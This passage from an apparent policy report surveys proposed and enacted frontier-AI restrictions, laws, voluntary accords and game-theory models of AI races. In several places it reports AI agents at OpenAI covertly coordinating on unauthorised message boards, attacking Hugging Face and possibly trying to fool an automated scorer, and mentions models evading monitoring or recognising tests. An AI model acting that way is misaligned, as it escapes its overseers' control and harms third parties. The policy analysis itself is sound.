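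*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of a common type predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be another text on which it has very low perplexity but predicts wrongly. Low perplexity on a test therefore does not guarantee correct answers, which is another reason for caution. This matters less when setting a limit based on a large and varied body of text than when choosing between two similar models, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has little text its models have not already seen.

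Kaplan would keep the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, and add three measures: the model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two relate much more directly to the danger than text prediction does, but they are harder to measure, and a company could understate them.

Neither side has proposed a number. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) reads OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point as long as the companies set each limit, judge their own safeguards and then decide to move on. If an outside body made those decisions, the same scheme could become a real restriction. That body would still have to decide which perplexity is too low, and perplexity does not measure how a model compares with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky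 remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

### Banning superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would avoid the need to keep adjusting limits, but the law would have to define superintelligence. The usual definition doesn't specify how far a system must exceed the best humans, or at which tasks. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system could also be capable of escaping control without meeting the definition. A looser definition, such as superiority at most cognitive tasks, would cover such a system, but also others that pose little danger.

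An inspector can only establish that a system is superintelligent after someone has built it, and by then a ban on building one has already failed. A developer also needs to know before a training run whether it is legal, but nobody can reliably predict what a run will produce.

In practice, a ban therefore has to prohibit something else that leads to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares chose chips and research on algorithms, and Cohen and colleagues chose long-term planning agents. A ban could also cover AI research done without human involvement, which Amodei and Kaplan both say companies must avoid. Each substitute has the weaknesses of the measure it uses, so legislators who want a ban still have to choose a measure. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers who reached the limit could move on once they had good enough safeguards, while the ban would stay in force until its conditions for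 lifting were met, or permanently.

### Choosing between the restrictions

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a slowdown should depend on evidence of danger. Amodei's capability thresholds would not slow a company that improved its safety fast enough, whereas caps on research compute slow every company they cover, even one whose models are perfectly safe. If tests and safety cases were reliable, Amodei's approach would give the same protection without slowing safe companies. The incidents of 2026 suggest that they are not yet reliable enough, which favours a cap or a long waiting period for the final steps towards automated research. Conditional rules make more sense for less dangerous stages, where a mistaken approval would do limited harm.

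| Restriction | What inspectors measure | Who checks | What the developer may not do | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | A regulator, from chip records | Train or release a model above the line without meeting extra duties | Better software puts dangerous models below the line |
| Capability tests | What the finished model can do | The developer now; public or licensed testers under Amodei's plan | Release or use the model without stronger safeguards | Models recognise tests, or become dangerous with better software around them |
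| Safety case | How well the evidence supports the claim of safety | A regulator | Proceed before the regulator accepts the case | Nobody agrees on how much evidence is enough |
| Waiting period | Days since the auditor received the model's fingerprint | An auditor | Use the new model for AI research | Research continues with the previous model |
| Cap on research compute | Share of compute spent on making AI more capable | An auditor | Exceed the permitted share | Companies relabel or hide work, or buy more chips |
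| Perplexity limit | How well the pretrained model predicts text | Nobody outside the companies so far | Go past the limit without sufficient safeguards | Progress moves to reinforcement learning, or developers game the score |
| Ban on superintelligence | A substitute, such as chips or the autonomy of AI research | National regulators and an international body | Build the system at all | The substitute misses a dangerous system, or a state ignores the ban |

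## How far law and voluntary commitments have gone

Officials can stop a dangerous AI system before it does harm only if they learn of the danger in time and have the power to act. In early December 2026, most of the binding rules for frontier AI gave governments information but no power to stop a dangerous system. The European Union and China could keep a model off their own markets, but their rules mostly did not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. In the United States, several bills would have let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

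### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice explains how to comply, and its signatories must always assess the risk of losing control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

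The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if that is more), and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But developers do not need permission to release a model, so the Commission has to find the danger and act quickly. A recall from the European market would not stop a company from using the model in California. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, which leaves a large gap if the danger comes from a model that is helping to build its successor.

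China checks some AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. The authorities can therefore stop a chatbot before launch, but they look mainly for illegal or politically unwelcome content. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they have much the same gap as the European law.

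China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control more directly. The second version, published in September 2025, lists this among the risks of AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitor AI risks better.

### American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

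New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has a third such law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

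None of these laws lets an official forbid a release. They do make a company's published safety plan legally binding, so a developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model can face a penalty if it releases the model anyway. But each company writes its own plan, and the penalty can come only after the model is released.

The laws may also miss serious warnings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definition of a critical safety incident in California and New York generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The definition also includes cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they injured nobody and did very little economic damage. Under such a definition, OpenAI's duty to report the attack might depend on whether trying to fool an automated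 scorer counts as evading controls.

### The White House Accord

President Trump opposes new restrictions on American AI companies. In September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration has relied on voluntary agreements instead. In June he signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to two members of Congress writing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

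On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should establish:

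1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

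The controls apply during training, so in principle they cover a model earlier than most laws do. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, it is to write its standards for internal controls and create an independent committee to review its compliance. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before the company has written the standards they are meant to check. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the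 meeting, says the parties had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

Even if every company meets the deadlines, nothing in the four layers requires a company to halt its model when an auditor finds that its controls have failed. The board could do so, but it already had that power. The accord's main benefit would be to make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem.

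### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators like these can find out how a company uses a model long before its release, whereas an ordinary auditor may see only what the company chooses to show. Anthropic cannot veto the METR evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

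OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access might have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so a resident evaluator would have had a chance to notice. But an evaluator who finds something dangerous can only tell the company and, after any redactions, the public, and a delay of even a few weeks could make the warning useless.

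The arrangements are also voluntary, so the least careful company can decline to take part. The Democratic senator Schiff (2026) calls in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for a law that would require independent monitors at every AI company.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from early December that would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much a developer has to prove.

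The **FRONTIER Act**, the revised bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least demanding of the three. It would have independent organisations evaluate the models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

An earlier version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the 10^26 threshold, so a company could not have avoided the audit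 by keeping most of its models below it.

**The MONITOR Act.** Adam Schiff introduced this bill in the Senate on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. When the evidence is unclear, the developer would have to wait for approval, whereas without licensing it could release the model unless an official found sufficient reason to stop it.

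Hashim and colleagues consider the **SAFE AI Act** the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

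The draft is the only one of the three that would let officials control the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources companies put into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The power over resources also seems broad enough to let CAISI cap research compute, as the AI Futures Project wants.

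Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. But the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the evaluators best placed to detect such a danger might not be in place until much later.

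Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would go much further. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

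Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that aims to prevent superintelligence by banning systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing chatbots can already deceive people, so the ban, read literally, might cover many systems now on sale. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

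Some narrower bills would each provide only one of the necessary tools. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors by themselves. A government would need this information for a rule triggered by automated research, but the bill would not impose such a rule. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A kill switch is useful only if someone notices the emergency, and OpenAI's agents coordinated for almost five days before their attack ended.

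### How much proof a block would need

The power to block a model is of little use if the legal test for using it is too strict. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in the autumn, and Politico obtained a copy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

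A regulator could perhaps show that harm is imminent from a model that gives novices a working recipe for a pathogen. This would be much harder to show for a model that behaves well in tests but might behave differently later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for a broader power that would also cover training and internal use.

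Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer but does not create better tests. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist. Any regulator created by these bills would face the same problem. A law could fund research into these methods, but until that research succeeds, officials would have to use weak evidence to decide whether to approve models.

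### Whether Congress will act

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The December bills also came very late in the session. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

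### Whether federal law should override state laws

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the override could cover the three state laws on frontier developers.

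Supporters want to spare companies different rules in every state. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". A frontier model is the same product everywhere, so its developer may in practice have to follow the strictest state's rules.

Opponents fear that Congress will replace strong laws with weak ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups made a similar point in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), and asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

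Opponents of overriding state AI laws have gained ground, but the dispute is not over. The July version of the FRONTIER Act overrode state rules on only three functions, and none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. Amodei, whose company's draft would have overridden some state laws, wrote in November that states should be free to go further in most areas. In September, however, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

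If Congress created a real power to block dangerous models, losing the existing state laws would matter less, because they mostly provide information. The worst combination would be a federal law that also only provided information but stopped states from doing more. A three-year federal override of state laws that began in early 2027 would last until 2030, and several of the shorter forecasts expect superhuman AI researchers before then. States have also moved faster than Congress, which has yet to pass a law comparable to California's.

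### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Johnson said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." A company can legally slow down on its own, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its next training run by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and agreeing with those rivals to slow down together could be a crime.

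The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually treat a plain agreement to produce less as illegal without asking whether the companies had good reasons. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train better models for six months, customers would have to wait for a better product, and an antitrust lawyer could describe the pause as an agreement to produce less. The companies would risk criminal prosecution and lawsuits for three times the damage they caused.

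Safety is not a reliable defence in US antitrust law. In 1978, an association of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that judges may not decide whether competition is good for the public in a particular industry and that requests for exemptions should go to Congress.

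There is good reason for this suspicion. In 1969, the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that would have reduced their cars' pollution. The carmakers settled. AI companies could abuse an agreement in a similar way by describing a pause in competition as a safety measure, or by also agreeing to delay expensive safeguards.

A pacing agreement among the companies, which state lawmakers requested in September, carries the greatest antitrust risk. The White House Accord is less risky because it concerns controls and audits, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and their lawyers will have to keep release dates and research budgets out of those meetings. A bill described by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would let developers share information about security threats. It includes protections against anti-competitive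 behaviour and does not authorise a joint slowdown.

Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption that lets companies agree on a pace of AI development under government supervision. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits, but it is unclear whether an AI slowdown would qualify. The simplest solution is for the government to set the pace itself, because a company that obeys a limit under a law like the SAFE AI Act does not need an agreement with anyone. Antitrust law obstructs the main voluntary alternative to binding rules, which is an argument for adopting them.

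### Public opinion

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said that AI was developing too fast. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for their newsletter, *Transformer*, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

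These answers give politicians a reason to act but little guidance on how. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, fake videos or children's use of chatbots, and a waiting period for frontier models would do little about these. The Gallup question also combined AI safety with data security, a much more familiar concern. Support for a particular measure could fall once its opponents described the cost or the risk of losing to China.

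### Which measures inform, test or block

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who receives information | Who tests | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Developer; the Commission can also test | The Commission, on the EU market |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Chinese authorities | Developer, before public launch | The authorities, for public services |
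| California's SB 53 | In force | State and public | Developer | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | State and public | Developer | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company's board | Internal team and external auditor | Only the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | The company, and the public after redactions | METR and other outside groups | Only the company |
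| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Federal regulator | Independent organisations | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Federal regulator | Independent organisations | Federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal regulator | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Bill | New federal department | For the new department to decide | The department, in addition to the ban itself |
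| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | – | – | Department of Homeland Security, in an emergency |

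## Why rivalry between states makes restraint difficult

A government can force its own companies to slow down, but it cannot force foreign governments to slow theirs. Opponents of early limits conclude that a state that holds back alone will give up the benefits of faster development, may lose its lead in AI, and may not reduce the danger, because a rival can still build the system that the state feared. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a ban on superintelligence in one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

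Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Beijing, too, has every reason to stop restraining its developers if it believes American laboratories are secretly advancing. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

A government might race even if it took the danger seriously. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States refrains, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain military dominance. The United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control by either country, so it builds superintelligence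 because that carries the lower risk.

This calculation treats China's choice as fixed. If American restraint lowered the chance that China would build superintelligence to 5%, the United States should hold back. Researchers use game theory to work out what happens when each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### A game for two states

Suppose AI cannot cause a catastrophe, and two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The table shows what one state receives. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

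| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 2 |
| **Race** | 10 | 4 |

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race to build advanced AI or hold back. If its rival holds back, a state gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back does not help, because each state gains by breaking it.

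Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a chance *p* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with −100 instead of their usual payoff. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth

(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 100 = 10 − 110*p*.

Holding back is still worth 6, so it is the better choice once *p* exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6%. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 4 − 104*p* and holding back is worth 2 − 102*p*. Racing is then better by 2 − 2*p*, however likely the catastrophe is, because the rival has already created the danger. With *p* at 5%, the payoffs are:

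| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −3.1 |
| **Race** | 4.5 | −1.2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both race. In either case, neither gains by switching alone. Both prefer mutual restraint, but each will choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same.

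*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule for when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. According to the post, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than this suggests, since a safe superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. A leader who thought that way would race even at much higher risks.

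In the stag hunt, one can also calculate how much trust is enough. The table uses the same payoffs as before.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | How likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 4% | 83% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% |

Katzke and Futerman rely on this effect when they argue that even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement possible. But the worse it is to lose, the more trust an agreement requires. If the payoff for holding back alone were −10 instead of 2, because the winner would dominate the loser, a state that put the risk at 5% would need to be 90% sure that its rival would also hold back. The game would still be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but fear of losing can make the necessary trust unattainable.

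The game assumes that both states agree on *p* and suffer equally in a catastrophe, that they choose once and at the same time, and that there is no danger if both hold back. It also assumes that the danger is no greater when both states race than when only one does. This last assumption would be right if the first superintelligence could stop all later ones, because then only the winner's mistakes would matter.

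If each race instead carried a separate 5% risk, two races would carry a combined risk of 9.75%. Joining a race would then be worth −6.1 and staying out −3.1, so a state should hold back even if its rival does not. The objection to holding back alone is therefore strongest if the first superintelligence determines the outcome, and much weaker if every additional project adds risk.

### Racing to the precipice

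In the two-state game, a country can only race or not race, but real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and most later work on AI races starts from its model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

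A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it does. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Reducing safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning safely instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

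*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because differences in skill then matter more than shortcuts. The formula changes with what the teams know, though safety can never exceed 1:

| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ* / (*e* × *n*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
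| Every team's capability | *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is the winner's lead over the next team |

The risk of disaster is 1 minus the winner's average safety. If two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* = 2 know neither team's capability, each sets its safety *s* to 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both are as careful as possible and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/2. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and the average risk is 42%.

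Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities. At maximum enmity, the second team considers defeat as bad as disaster, so it will take any risk that gives it a chance of winning. The leader can then be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.25, it accepts a 75% risk of disaster. It might be more careful if it knew less about the teams' capabilities.

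Putting other numbers into the equations, still with *μ* = 2, shows how much the other factors matter:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the risk in the two cases where the risk is above zero. The left-hand column matters least today, because developers publish test scores and follow each other's releases closely. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013 fairly well, since nobody knew then how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

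### What later models changed

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. With two states whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)].

*m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 0, chance alone decides the race, and as *m* grows, the model approaches the original one. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main plotted example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When *m* is lower, luck matters more and public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard. The warning about information therefore applies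 mainly to close races in which a small lead decides the outcome.

Openness also makes restraint easier when rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Any firm whose capabilities get ahead of safety exposes both to disaster. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves, without any government forcing them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable. But if each firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

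These findings conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues examined what happens when rivals know each other's strength, while Fudenberg and Koh focused on whether rivals can see each other's actions. An inspector who confirmed that a country was keeping to a limit, without revealing how good its models were, could provide the useful information while withholding most of the harmful information.

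Several studies examine the side that is behind in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a lagging state which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues report another finding from this research, that a wider gap between the states makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high but safer when it is low. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural experiment with a two-player race, falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe moves. These moves brought faster progress and more immediate reward but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how governments would treat a danger to everyone.

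Researchers disagree most about whether the danger of catastrophe can deter a race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it cannot, because every player suffers the same catastrophe, so the risk counts equally against each player's options and cancels out. Something similar happens in the two-state game when the rival is already racing. But the risk does not cancel out if a state's restraint can keep the dangerous system from being built.

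Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which two states either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. A state that pauses may still finish first, and would then do so safely, so even a pause by one state reduces the danger. For two evenly matched and very hostile states that are fairly sure how to build superintelligence, their equations give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe victory | What the states do |
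|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise race |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of the other |

If one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the state behind it takes the chance to race. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but anyone can check the equations. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is weaker. It consists largely of open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes, none of which shows that a president would give up a lead.

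Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, allow for both possibilities. Let *A* be the value of developing AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, and *c* the expected cost to each country if anyone develops it hastily. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country still finishes before a hasty one. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

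(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and otherwise a game in which mutual restraint is stable. Suppose *A* is 10 and *B* is 2. If a careful country has a 20% chance of finishing first, the left-hand side is 2.4, and any expected cost above that makes restraint stable. If its chance is 40%, a cost above 0.8 is enough. Anything that reduces the benefit of haste or shares the gains from AI more evenly therefore makes cooperation easier, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

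Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. If careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, cooperation can last as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Once AGI seems close, the prize for developing it outweighs those benefits, and the threat of later retaliation is a weaker deterrent because there may be no later round. This favours negotiating early, but an agreement could hold for years and then, when it would matter most, collapse because AGI seems close.

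### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a race even if neither wants to dominate the other. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises it, when a state arms itself to be safer, it threatens others, who respond in kind until everyone is less secure. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to separate, because a model that finds security flaws for its owner to repair can also find flaws to attack.

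The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy makes restraint harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and that the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

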